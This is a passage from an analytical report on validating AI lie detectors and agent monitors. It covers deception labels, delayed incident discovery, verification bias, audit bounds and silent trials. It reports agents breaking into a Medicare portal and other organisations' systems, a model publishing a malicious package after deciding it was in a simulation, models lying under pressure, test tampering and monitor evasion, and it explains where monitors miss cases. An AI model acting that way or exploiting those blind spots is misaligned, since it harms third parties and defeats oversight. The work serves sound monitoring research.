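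Here, no researcher taught the model to lie for an experiment. The occasional correct answers show that the model has some of the knowledge it contradicts, but not that it believes a fact while denying it. The researchers also chose the questions on which one Qwen model was least accurate, which will tend to include any it couldn't answer. The labels are good evidence of suppressed knowledge across the dataset, but weaker evidence of it in a single sentence. They also don't show intent, since the model may have learned the official answer without learning to mislead.

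### Asking the same question twice

A detector developed on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody could tell without labelled examples of strategic deception. Researchers can still test whether a detector generalises from one kind of simple lie to another.

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. Then they asked again under pressure, for instance by giving the model a role with a reason to deny the truth or by threatening to shut it down. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie and asked a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" to test whether the model would stick to it. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed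 the candidates with access to the correct answers.

About 25% of the labels changed in that last review. Many of the changes concerned sycophancy, where a model abandons its answer to agree with the user. Suppose a model guesses at random between two answers each time. In a quarter of cases, it will first disagree with the user's view and then agree after hearing it, even if the view had no influence. In another quarter, it will switch away from the user's view, so an evaluator can detect random switching by counting those cases too. The original labels counted only the switches towards the user's view.

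The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B to answer whether it had lied. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than without fine-tuning. A detector trained on one form of denied ability worked on another, but one trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned what each setting looks like.

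Faulty labels could produce the same pattern. If some of the "lies" are reflexes and others are performances, there may be no common feature for a detector to learn. The experiment can't distinguish faulty labels from a failure of the training method.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone. However, most of the prompts supplied definitions of lying, and one contained the full instructions GPT-5 was given as judge. The high scores therefore partly reflect Qwen applying the same rule as the judge. GPT-5 agreed with the one human annotator on about 53 of 65 examples.

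### What the procedure leaves open

Asking a model the same question twice, once in a neutral setting, is a fairly good way to tell deception from ignorance, because a model that answers correctly in the neutral setting presumably knows the answer. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that this does much less to address the three objections that Smith and colleagues raise.

Reflexes are hard to label. When Hopkins and colleagues marked one option in a multiple-choice question with a star, models often chose it and then justified the choice from the subject matter, without mentioning the star. These explanations are labelled as lies about the model's reasons. But the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to why the model chose the answer, which would make the explanation an invention rather than a known falsehood. Asking the model "Are you sure?" doesn't settle this,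 since a reflex can produce the same answer again.

The dataset still contains role-play, some of it from MASK scenarios, and the researchers consider those labels less certain. It also still contains cases where the model's belief changed. The neutral question shows what the model believes in a neutral setting, but the follow-up question is asked in the pressured setting, where a model that had sincerely adopted a new belief would also stand by it. GPT-5 can't reliably filter out these cases because its rubric requires it to judge the content and not to infer intent.

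Follow-up prompts could help with each objection. To check for role-play, an evaluator can tell the model to stop playing a role and see whether it corrects itself. To check for a changed belief, the evaluator can give the model a task in the same conversation that depends on the belief but offers no reason to mislead, as the French translation did.

For reflexes, Shkolnikov suggests checking whether the model favours a falsehood only when the falsehood benefits it. In a simulated stock-trading task, a model that traded on inside information keeps its gains by denying it, while a model that didn't trade gains nothing by claiming that it did. If the model favours the false answer equally in both cases, it may just be bad at reporting what happened. If it favours the false answer only when that protects a gain, the benefit of misleading someone is probably part of why it does so. Evaluators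 should compare the probabilities the model gives to the true and false answers, because random sampling will occasionally produce the false answer even when the model strongly favours the truth.

Even a positive result wouldn't show that the model came up with the strategy itself, since it could have learned it from training data or taken it from its assigned role. Shkolnikov treats the strategy's origin as a separate question. The origin hardly matters for most monitors, because a borrowed strategy can do as much damage as an original one.

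### When does a lie begin?

To claim that a detector gives early warning of deception, we need to know when the model decided to deceive as well as whether it did, and there may be no moment when it decided. Shkolnikov imagines a model that secretly picks a number from 1 to 10 and replies only "DONE". Suppose many copies run without any randomness until the user asks for the number, and only the final answer is sampled, so that some copies say 7 and others say 3. The copies were in exactly the same state until the answer was sampled, so none of them can have settled on its own number beforehand.

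If an evaluator reruns an agent several times from the same point and the agent sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, then whether it would lie wasn't fixed at that point. If the evaluator later asks the agent when it decided to lie, the agent will produce a new answer, which isn't a record of an earlier decision.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the moment of commitment by measuring how each step of the reasoning changes the chance of a deceptive ending. Let $q_k$ be the chance that the run ends in deception if the model continues from the end of step $k$. The effect of that step is then

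$$\Delta_k = q_k - q_{k-1}$$

The study uses five settings in which deception is useful but the prompt never asks for it, including a bluffing game, a car sale and a negotiation. Its label records whether the model took a deceptive action. In deceptive runs, the share with an identifiable juncture ranged from 16% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to 58% for a small Qwen model. (Since a model selling a car is still playing a part, the role-play objection applies here too.)

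For the remaining runs, an evaluator has no clear moment of commitment from which to measure lead time. The first false statement is a more dependable reference event because it has a definite place in the text. A monitor could still give a useful warning before that statement if it detected that a lie had become likely, but the evaluator would have to score the warning as a forecast, not as detection of a decision already made.

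### What a narrower label can support

In one reply to Google DeepMind's paper, a co-author of the study by Wang and colleagues accepts the difficulties but defends the focus on statements that the model believes to be false. The co-author argues that researchers can measure whether a model believes many factual claims, so they should be able to detect when it says otherwise. This is plausible for stable facts that a model states consistently across many contexts, but less convincing for claims about the model's own goals, because Llama's false confessions show that a model's testimony about its goals may be poor evidence.

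A still narrower label doesn't depend on what the model believes. An evaluator could report that a monitor detects answers that contradict what the same model says when asked neutrally, with the questions repeated enough times to rule out random changes. This would help a developer find situations in which pressure makes a model's answers unreliable, whether the model is lying, playing a role or has changed its belief. A user who gets a false answer about a product recall is misled in any of these cases. But the evaluator can't conclude from a low rate of contradictions that the model has no hidden goal.

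Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish between a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several and may respond to something that merely accompanies lying. Under the strong hope, a detector would support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

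Another reply is that playing a deceiver and being one may not differ in any useful way for a language model, which may have no single real character underneath its roles. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would drop the role if the stakes became real. That is a claim about behaviour, but it is hard to test without creating real danger, because a model can't easily tell a real emergency from an invented one.

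Evaluators can also avoid labelling individual statements. Smith and colleagues propose games in which players sometimes gain by lying. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector must be supplying useful information. That information could still be specific to the game, such as which role a player has drawn, so the evaluator would need to test the detector in other games too.

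## What happens to the labels once a monitor is in use?

Unlike the fixed labels in a finished test set, the labels for a monitor in use keep changing, and the monitor influences them. An incident gets no label until someone discovers it. Reviewers mostly look where the monitor has alerted, so they rarely see what it missed. A correct alert can also lead people to prevent the harm that would have confirmed it.

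### Cases that nobody has found yet

Incident records usually count a run as good until someone finds a problem with it. Suppose a monitor alerts on 100 runs and 40 of them are bad, but people have so far discovered only half of those 40. On paper there are 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so measured precision is 20% when the true figure is 40%. If people have discovered a share $F$ of the flagged bad runs by the day the evaluator fixes the labels, and haven't mislabelled any good runs, then

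$$\text{measured precision} = F \times \text{true precision}$$

Late discovery can also make sensitivity look too high. Suppose one month's traffic contains 100 bad runs. The monitor flags 60 of them, and reviewers confirm all 60 within a week. The other 40 can be discovered only through complaints, which have revealed ten so far. Measured sensitivity is 60 out of 70, or 86%. It will fall to 60% if the remaining 30 are discovered, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Recent months will therefore tend to look better than older ones, and a developer could mistake this for an improvement in the monitor.

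Banks have the same problem with card fraud. Investigators can check a flagged payment within days, but the bank may learn of a missed fraud only when the cardholder reads a statement and disputes the charge. A bank can leave recent payments out of its evaluation until most disputes have had time to arrive. It can also scale up the early count. If half of all disputes normally arrive within a month, 20 known frauds at that point suggest a total of about 40. Both methods rely on a record of past delays, which covers only the frauds that someone eventually found. If a third of all frauds are never found, the true total in this example is about 60.

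### When did anyone know about the Medicare breach?

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June and others to 19 June, and both are right because of the time difference. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it at around 4 to 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

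OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old runs. It began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) also says the company learnt of it in August, so discovery took 43 to 54 days.

Anthropic had a similar experience. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company describes Claude models breaking into the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The dates make a useful comparison:

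| | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, earliest of the three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 19 June | April |
| Discovery by the developer | August, by the 12th | 24 July |
| Notice to those affected | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public disclosure | 24 September | 30 July |

Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to discover its earliest incident but only three days to notify the organisations. OpenAI discovered its breach sooner, in at most 54 days, but then waited at least 29 days before emailing the Australian agency that runs Medicare. Using the date of that email as the date of discovery would wrongly put OpenAI's discovery delay at 83 days.

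The label on the Medicare run therefore depends on whose records the evaluator uses and when. In OpenAI's records, the run would have counted as good on 31 July and bad on 31 August. An outside evaluator who relied on public reports would have counted it as good until 24 September. If a monitor had alerted on the run in June, an evaluation completed in July would have scored that alert as a false alarm.

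Waiting for complaints might never have produced a label, because the affected organisations had no equivalent of the statement a cardholder receives. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

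### Discoveries that come in batches

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By 24 July, the day after the review began, Anthropic had identified the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed. No one could have predicted those six from past discovery delays, because they surfaced when Anthropic decided to look.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first search also left out a separate batch of affected transcripts. One of Anthropic's models had broken into another organisation's system in January, and the company didn't find that incident until August.

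OpenAI's labels were still changing in October. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* describes the company working back through 50 petabytes of records month by month. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and expected to notify more. A notification doesn't necessarily mean that a bad run was confirmed, because OpenAI also notifies organisations when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. According to The Straits Times, the review goes back to November 2025, so it won't correct labels on older runs.

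Reviewing an alert promptly doesn't guarantee that its label is final. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents' activity was likely related to the attack on Hugging Face.

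An evaluator who used the staff's decision as the label would score the June alert as false. With the label "agents moved through the network by an improvised route", the alert was correct from the start. It is harder to say whether it should also count as a warning of the July attack, because anyone judging that now knows what happened next.

### Misses that nobody looks for

AI companies mostly check what their monitors flag. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which AI models read transcripts of what agents have already done and people judge the suspicious ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, a second stage at Anthropic filters out false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers. Researchers don't see any bad runs that this stage discards by mistake.

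When reviewers read only the alerts, every bad run they know about is one the monitor flagged, so the monitor's measured sensitivity is 100% however many bad runs it missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises, for instance, when only patients who test positive get a biopsy.

Checking a sample of unflagged runs helps only if the evaluator weights them correctly. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 runs. Reviewers check all 200 and find 50 bad ones, then check a random 5% of the other 9,800 and find two more. Each unflagged run they checked stands for 20 runs, so the monitor probably missed about 40 bad ones.

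| | Counting only the checked runs | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 56% |
| Specificity | 76% | 98% |

The Begg–Greenes correction (1983) formalises this weighting. It assumes that among runs with the same verdict from the monitor, reviewers were no more likely to check bad runs than good ones. If they had picked the 490 unflagged runs because users had complained about them, the two bad runs might be the only ones the monitor missed, but the correction would still give an estimate of 40.

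OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which avoid verification bias because the developer knows every label in advance. But these tests measure sensitivity only to attacks that somebody thought of. For example, nobody at Anthropic seems to have anticipated a test environment with an open internet connection.

### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose reviewers have confirmed 50 correct alerts, and the monitor has left another 100,000 runs unflagged. They read 300 of the unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If a share $r$ of the unflagged runs were bad, the probability of such a clean result would be

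$$(1-r)^{300}$$

The chance of the audit finding no bad runs falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1%, so the audit rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. (This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs audited.) But 1% of 100,000 runs is 1,000, so the monitor may have caught only 50 of 1,050 bad runs, a sensitivity of about 5%. The audit result is also consistent with the monitor having caught every bad run.

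Larger audits narrow the range slowly:

| Unflagged runs audited, none bad | Bad runs that could remain | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1,000 | 5% |
| 3,000 | About 98 | 34% |
| 30,000 | About 8 | 86% |

At five minutes per run, reading 30,000 runs would take 2,500 hours. These limits also assume that the reviewers recognise every bad run they read. If they missed half of them, finding no bad runs in an audit of 300 would give about the same limit as finding none in a perfect audit of 150.

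A small audit is much more informative about common misbehaviour than about rare misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion (an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission) in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset. If unflagged runs contained it at that rate, a random sample of 300 would include at least one case 99.7% of the time. Finding none would be good evidence that the monitor, or something else, had made such cases rarer among unflagged runs.

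Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on runs that scored just below the alert threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 unflagged runs fall in this group. Reviewers read half of them and find ten bad ones, which suggests 20 in the whole group. They also read 1,000 of the other 98,000 runs and find no bad ones. The 20 likely misses are useful for improving the monitor, but about 290 bad runs could remain among the 98,000, so the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 14%. A monitor's worst misses may well have very low scores, because it detected nothing wrong in them.

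Reading transcripts at random is impractical when the volume of traffic is very large and misbehaviour is rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search these chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

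Staff learn little from that check about the bad chats Sonnet failed to flag. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 bad chats remained among 133 million, they would have to read about four million chosen at random and find no bad ones. A developer in this position has to rely on an automated search and test that search on planted examples.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's even larger search for further break-ins, which had two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those transcripts. Anthropic says the scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

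Finding all four is encouraging, but four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity of only 47%. The known incidents may also be easier to find than the unknown ones, since earlier searches had already found them. The first stage excluded about 98% of the transcripts without Claude reviewing them, so reviewing a random sample of those would be valuable, although it couldn't rule out a handful of incidents.

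In routine monitoring, researchers who review 50 flagged runs a week could also read ten random unflagged ones. After a year they would have read 520, and if all were clean, they could put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of missed cases. They should draw the sample from all agent runs, including any that the monitor doesn't cover, because the monitor's records contain neither alerts nor misses for those runs. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, monitoring there doesn't cover all agent use.

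### When an alert prevents the harm

Suppose 50 agent runs will cause harm unless someone stops them. A monitor alerts on 40 of them and on 60 harmless runs, so its precision is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. Staff stop 36 of the 40 in time. If the evaluator labels a run bad only when harm occurred, four of the 100 alerts count as correct, and measured precision is 4%. Harm also occurred in the ten runs that the monitor missed, so its measured sensitivity is four out of 14, or 29%.

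Write $P$ for the true precision, $Se$ for the true sensitivity and $e$ for the share of correct alerts on which staff prevent the harm. The measured values are then

$$P' = P(1-e), \qquad Se' = \frac{Se\,(1-e)}{1 - e\,Se}$$

The monitor's measured performance falls as staff prevent more of the harm it flags. If staff had stopped only 20 of the 40 runs, its measured precision would have been 20% and its measured sensitivity 67%. At $e = 1$, both fall to zero, because the only remaining harm is what the monitor missed. A developer who retrained the monitor on these labels would train it to treat the stopped runs as safe.

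Doctors face this problem whenever a prediction leads to treatment. A model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, staff treat the patient early, and the patient recovers. The record then looks the same as if the model had raised a false alarm.

An intervention can also make an alert look more accurate than it was. A sepsis alert may prompt the orders that define the label. Similarly, an alert about an agent's run may lead investigators to examine that run much more closely than others, so they will find more to object to.

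The effect is smaller for monitors that read transcripts after the agent has acted. Their alerts come too late to prevent the action they flag, so that action's label is unaffected. The alerts can still prevent what the agent would have done next.

### Labelling the attempt

For a monitor that blocks actions, the simplest remedy is to label what the agent tried to do. The log contains the blocked command, so a reviewer can judge whether running it would have deleted files or opened a private system.

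The Australian case shows how much this choice can matter. The agent also visited the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. In September, the deputy prime minister said that the agent's dealings with this and two other sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But according to a timeline that Information Age later drew from the tabled documents, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal.

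An alert about the agent's activity on the institute's website would have come before the successful break-in. It would have counted as false if the labels recorded harm, since the agent obtained nothing private there, but as correct if they recorded attempts.

To label a run as an attempt, evaluators need to define what the agent was allowed to do. In Anthropic's tests, the assigned task was to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so the label "tried to break into a system" would also apply to runs that went as planned. The six bad runs differed because their targets were real. The evaluator would therefore have to label attempts on systems outside the test, even though the instructions had set no limits on where Claude could look.

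Some attempts that a monitor blocks would also have failed or been abandoned without it. A stolen password might have expired, or the agent might have reconsidered. One of Anthropic's models compromised a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped without intervention. If a monitor had blocked the model just before then, a reviewer reading the log couldn't have known that it was about to stop.

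### Replaying the run

To estimate what would have happened without the block, an evaluator can restore the agent to its state just before the block and let it continue several times in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its environment. If 14 of 20 replays end in harm, the estimated probability that the block prevented harm is 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. The evaluator can give the alert 70% credit, or count it as correct if the probability exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. Replaying runs that were neither flagged nor blocked is also useful, because a run may have ended safely only by luck.

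OpenAI tested new safeguards by rerunning a small set of internal environments in which a model had previously pursued misaligned actions. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI said the new safeguards caught far more of these actions. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on known failures, but weaker evidence that they work on new ones, because OpenAI had learnt from the known failures when it designed them. The test also can't measure false alarms, because it reran only bad cases.

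A sandbox may also change the outcome. It can't easily reproduce a government website that answers some requests and refuses others, and an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which fifteen real systems downloaded and ran.

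The sandbox also has to be actually isolated, because replaying a dangerous run in one that isn't could cause the harm that the original alert prevented. Anthropic believed its test environments had no internet access, and OpenAI describes a model that often responded to the limits of its sandbox by looking for ways around them.

### Running the monitor silently

In a silent trial, the monitor scores live traffic and stores its alerts, but nobody sees or acts on them until the trial ends. The alerts can't change what happens, so harm labels become usable again. They also can't influence reviewers, provided the reviewers choose which runs to check without looking at the stored alerts. Hospitals can test a sepsis model this way while doctors care for patients as usual.

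In a silent trial, nobody acts on the monitor's alerts, so harm can continue even when the monitor correctly detects it. If one run in 10,000 causes harm, a developer who wants to observe 50 harmful runs needs a trial of about 500,000 runs. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% would detect 40 of those harmful runs, and nobody would intervene. That may be acceptable if the harm is a wasted hour of computing, but not if the agent is breaking into another organisation's systems, because the people affected never agreed to take part.

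A developer can reduce the risk of a silent trial by keeping existing safeguards active and running only the new monitor silently behind them. The trial then measures what the new monitor would add to those safeguards, which is usually what the developer needs to know. The developer can also send the most serious alerts straight to a person and use attempt labels or replays for those cases, though the trial is then no longer fully silent.

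The usual ethical defence of a silent trial is that nobody is worse off than they would have been without the monitor. That defence weakens as evidence grows that the alerts are correct. The developer should therefore decide before the trial begins which results would end it early, and give someone outside the trial team access to the stored alerts so that they can apply that rule.

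## How should a monitor of AI behaviour be validated?

An evaluator who picks the reference event after seeing a monitor's alerts can nearly always find one that the alerts preceded. The best protection is to make these choices in a fixed order and look at the scores last. Yang and colleagues describe such a procedure for hospital models, and most of it applies to AI agents.

### Choices to make before seeing any scores

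The evaluator first writes down the claim to be tested about the monitor and the decision that depends on it. "The monitor gives early warning of test tampering" is too vague to test. A testable version is "When the monitor pages an engineer, the engineer will usually have time to stop the agent before it overwrites anything", which specifies the event and implies a minimum lead time. If engineers take 15 minutes to respond, a warning 10 minutes before the event is too late. A developer who only wants to know which finished runs to read needs no lead time, and so doesn't need to label when the tampering began in each run.

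The evaluator then fixes the label, the rule for dating its onset and the recognition proxy, along with a pass mark and the alternative definitions to try later. Yang and colleagues sort clinical proxies into four kinds. Each has a rough equivalent in an agent run:

| Kind of proxy | In a hospital | In an agent run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A note that mentions a suspected leak | The user asks why the agent is touching a folder | People often don't write their doubts down |
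| Investigation | An unplanned scan | An engineer opens the log | The check may have been routine |
| Action | Antibiotics | Someone refuses a permission or pauses the run | It comes after a person has already decided |
| Documentation | A discharge diagnosis | An incident report | It may come days late |

The rules also have to cover awkward cases, such as whether a scheduled log review counts as suspicion (it shouldn't) and what to do with runs in which nobody reacted. The evaluator needs to define the problem independently of whether anyone has noticed it, because if the label were "tampering that nobody has noticed yet", every correct alert would be early by definition.

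Severity grades belong in the same document. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company tested its new safeguards on replays and judged all the actions they still missed to be low-severity. In one of them, the model logged in to its user's other machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' machines. Some people would grade that as more severe. Grading every action before running the monitor would remove any suspicion that a miss had influenced the grade.

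Definitions usually need revising once people apply them to real transcripts, so evaluators should revise them on development data. Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of refusal, then compared their classifier with the same validation set that had prompted the change. The second comparison therefore wasn't a test on unseen cases, which would have required a fresh sample.

### Freezing the record

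The monitor and the reviewers must judge each moment using only information that existed at that moment. An agent's command has a start time, a result time, and a time when the text reached the monitor. If the deployed monitor reads transcripts only at the end of each turn, a score the evaluator later computes for step 40 might not have been available until step 60. Evaluators should therefore record each alert with the time when the deployed system could have raised it.

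Yang and colleagues also warn against using the final version of a record to reconstruct an earlier moment. Agents on long tasks often summarise their earlier work to save space, and a summary written at step 200 may describe step 40 with hindsight, so the evaluator needs the original text. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards. OpenAI recommends this to make incident investigations reliable, but the same archive would let an evaluator reconstruct what was visible at each step.

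Reviewers then label the runs without seeing the monitor's alerts or how each run ended. Yang and colleagues suggest either showing reviewers the record in instalments and locking each verdict before revealing the next instalment, or showing different reviewers the same run up to different points. A second reviewer should independently recheck a sample that covers every kind of verdict, because rechecking only the disputed cases would miss mistakes the first reviewer was confident about.

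### Comparing monitors fairly

The evaluator sets the alert threshold on separate runs, at a false-alarm rate that the people receiving the alerts can tolerate, and sets every baseline to the same rate. Useful baselines include random alarms, the step number, the current rate of misbehaviour and a keyword search. Dubois and colleagues recommend running several methods side by side and reading the cases where they disagree. Their keyword search for refusals used terms such as "dangerous" and "sorry" and missed agents that refused in other words, so they had good reason to pay for a language model.

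A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but the evaluator can still match the rates by adding random alerts to the quieter method. Suppose a judge catches 60% of bad runs with a 10% false-alarm rate, and a keyword search catches 50% with a 5% rate. If the search also flags a random share $r$ of the runs it had passed, its false-alarm rate reaches 10% when

$$0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10$$

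which gives $r \approx 5.3\%$. Its sensitivity is then $0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.053$, or about 53%. The judge's advantage is seven percentage points, not ten.

The evaluator repeats the comparison with each alternative label chosen at the start and publishes all the results. Early sensitivity is the best main measure of timing because it counts missed events.

Uncertainty should be calculated by run, since neighbouring steps in a run are nearly copies of one another. If $n$ runs each have $m$ checks, and checks in the same run have a correlation of $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

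$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent checks. With 300 runs, 25 checks per run and a correlation of 0.5, the 7,500 checks are worth about 577. In practice, an evaluator can get the right margin by resampling whole runs. If many runs attempt the same task, it is safer to resample whole tasks.

### New behaviours, models and users

A monitor will meet kinds of misbehaviour that its developers didn't anticipate, so it should be tested on at least one kind that was left out of its training and tuning. AutoMonitor-Bench includes a test of this sort, in which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model as a monitor. Training on insecure code cut the monitor's miss rate for such code from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of the secure programs. But its miss rate rose to 86% on coding tasks in which a model exploits loopholes.

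More varied training data didn't solve the problem. After training on the full set of 153,581 examples, the monitor missed 70% of cases of a form of specification gaming that it hadn't been trained on, compared with 49% for the untrained model. Training on sycophantic answers lowered the miss rate almost everywhere, but only because the monitor flagged 64% to 93% of honest responses. An evaluator who tested only on behaviour from the training data, or reported only misses, would have called at least one of these monitors a success.

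The test runs should also resemble those the monitor will be used on, including in length, as OpenAI recommends for safety evaluations. Longer runs give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, as longer hospital stays do.

A monitor's accuracy can also depend on who is working with the agent. Yang and colleagues construct an example in which a model relies on clinicians' actions. One group judges patients correctly 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the model learns from an equal mixture of both. It gives every patient whose clinician acts a 75% chance of having the condition. The same model is then 90% accurate in the first group and 60% accurate in the second. A monitor that reacts to users' objections could likewise do well in a trial with expert programmers and badly with beginners, who object less often to the right things.

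### Three tests for noticing a problem before people do

A good score at predicting eventual incidents is not enough to show that a monitor recognises a problem before people do, because a model can predict events perfectly and still alert only after people have recognised them (Proposition S5). Yang and colleagues ask for three tests.

Reviewers create an independent reference by deciding when the problem first became recognisable, using only what was visible at each moment. For an agent, they might read the transcript ten steps at a time and ask at each stop whether what they have read so far justifies pausing the run. The runs they review have to include some that ended well. An agent that starts to disable a test and then restores it has still departed from its task, so the reviewers should record the departure even though no harm followed.

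The evaluator compares the monitor's output with the reviewers' labels to check whether its scores separate the moments before and after the problem became recognisable, whether its stated probabilities are accurate, and how many false alerts it raises per unit of time. Labels of eventual incidents can't replace the reviewers' labels, because the same incident records can fit different rates of recognisable departures. Suppose that 30% of one group of runs and 70% of another end in an incident. If every recognisable departure leads to an incident and nothing else does, then 30% and 70% of the runs contained a departure. If departures lead to incidents 80% of the time, and 20% of the other runs also have incidents, then 17% and 83% of the runs contained one.

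**Timing against the proxy.** Suppose the reviewers see no reason to pause a run at step 80 but do at step 90, and the user objects at step 130. The problem became recognisable somewhere after step 80 and no later than step 90. An alert can then fall into one of these positions:

| Alert at step | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 75 | A forecast, made before the problem was recognisable |
| 85 | Order unknown |
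| 90 | The problem was recognisable, but perhaps only from this step |
| 110 | Recognition before the user's objection, with a lead of 20 steps |
| 140 | Too late |

An engineer who opened the transcript at the step 75 alert would find nothing wrong yet and might dismiss the alert, even though it looks the most impressive. It needs to be scored as a forecast, by how often such alerts come true. Of these alerts, only the one at step 110 clearly meets the conservative rule for recognising a visible problem first, though those at steps 85 and 90 may have done so too.

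The user objected 40 to 50 steps after the problem became recognisable. A monitor relying on recognition alone could have flagged the problem at most that much earlier than the user did. This delay is worth measuring before anyone builds a monitor, because if users usually object within five steps, a monitor can add little while they are watching.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to let coding agents work overnight with nobody watching. It claims that its monitor detects test tampering before the people using the agent do. To pass, the monitor must raise an alert before the first human reaction in at least half of the runs where somebody reacted, while alerting on about 5% of good runs. It must also do better than a keyword search that alerts on the same share of good runs.

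The main proxy for when tampering was recognised is the first objection, refused permission or pause, and the alternative is the incident report. Three reviewers read each run ten steps at a time, and their majority verdict decides when tampering became recognisable. The monitor runs silently on 300 daytime runs, behind the existing safeguards.

The reviewers find recognisable tampering in 60 runs. The monitor alerts on 48 of these, and on 12 of the 240 good runs, which is 5%. Repeated alerts bring the total on good runs to 15 in 60,000 steps, or one false alert per 4,000 steps. In 50 of the 60 bad runs, a person reacted and later filed a report. The monitor's first alerts in those 50 runs fall as follows:

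| First alert | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before tampering was recognisable | 3 |
| Between the last "no" and the first "yes" from reviewers | 7 |
| After the first "yes", before a person reacted | 6 |
| After a person reacted, before the report | 26 |
| Never | 8 |

The monitor flagged tampering before the report in 42 of the 50 runs (84%, 95% interval 71% to 93%), and the keyword search did so in 30. A developer who had chosen the report as the reference event could say that the monitor gives early warning of most tampering.

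The monitor alerted before the first human reaction in 16 runs (32%, with an interval from 20% to 47%), and the keyword search did so in 15. Even the top of the monitor's interval is below the pass mark, and its advantage over the search has almost disappeared. Only 6 of the 16 alerts were clear cases of the monitor recognising tampering that was already visible.

This comparison excludes ten bad runs because nobody ever reacted to them. The monitor alerted on six of these, and those may be its most valuable alerts. Counting all six as early would raise the result to 22 of 60, or 37%, which is still a failure.

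The evaluator then removes the human reactions, and the agent's replies to them, from the 26 runs in which a person reacted first. Without them, the monitor alerts before the report in only nine of those runs. There would be no human reactions overnight, so this result matters more for the decision than the 84% does.

The monitor doesn't justify leaving agents unattended. But the developer could reasonably deploy it so that engineers hear about daytime tampering sooner than they do from incident reports, because a user's objection may otherwise not reach anyone outside the conversation.

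Three reviewers spending half an hour on each run would need 450 hours for this trial. Yang and colleagues allow manual review of a sample chosen in advance, provided the evaluator records how likely each run was to be included and weights the results accordingly.

### Where existing tests get their ground truth

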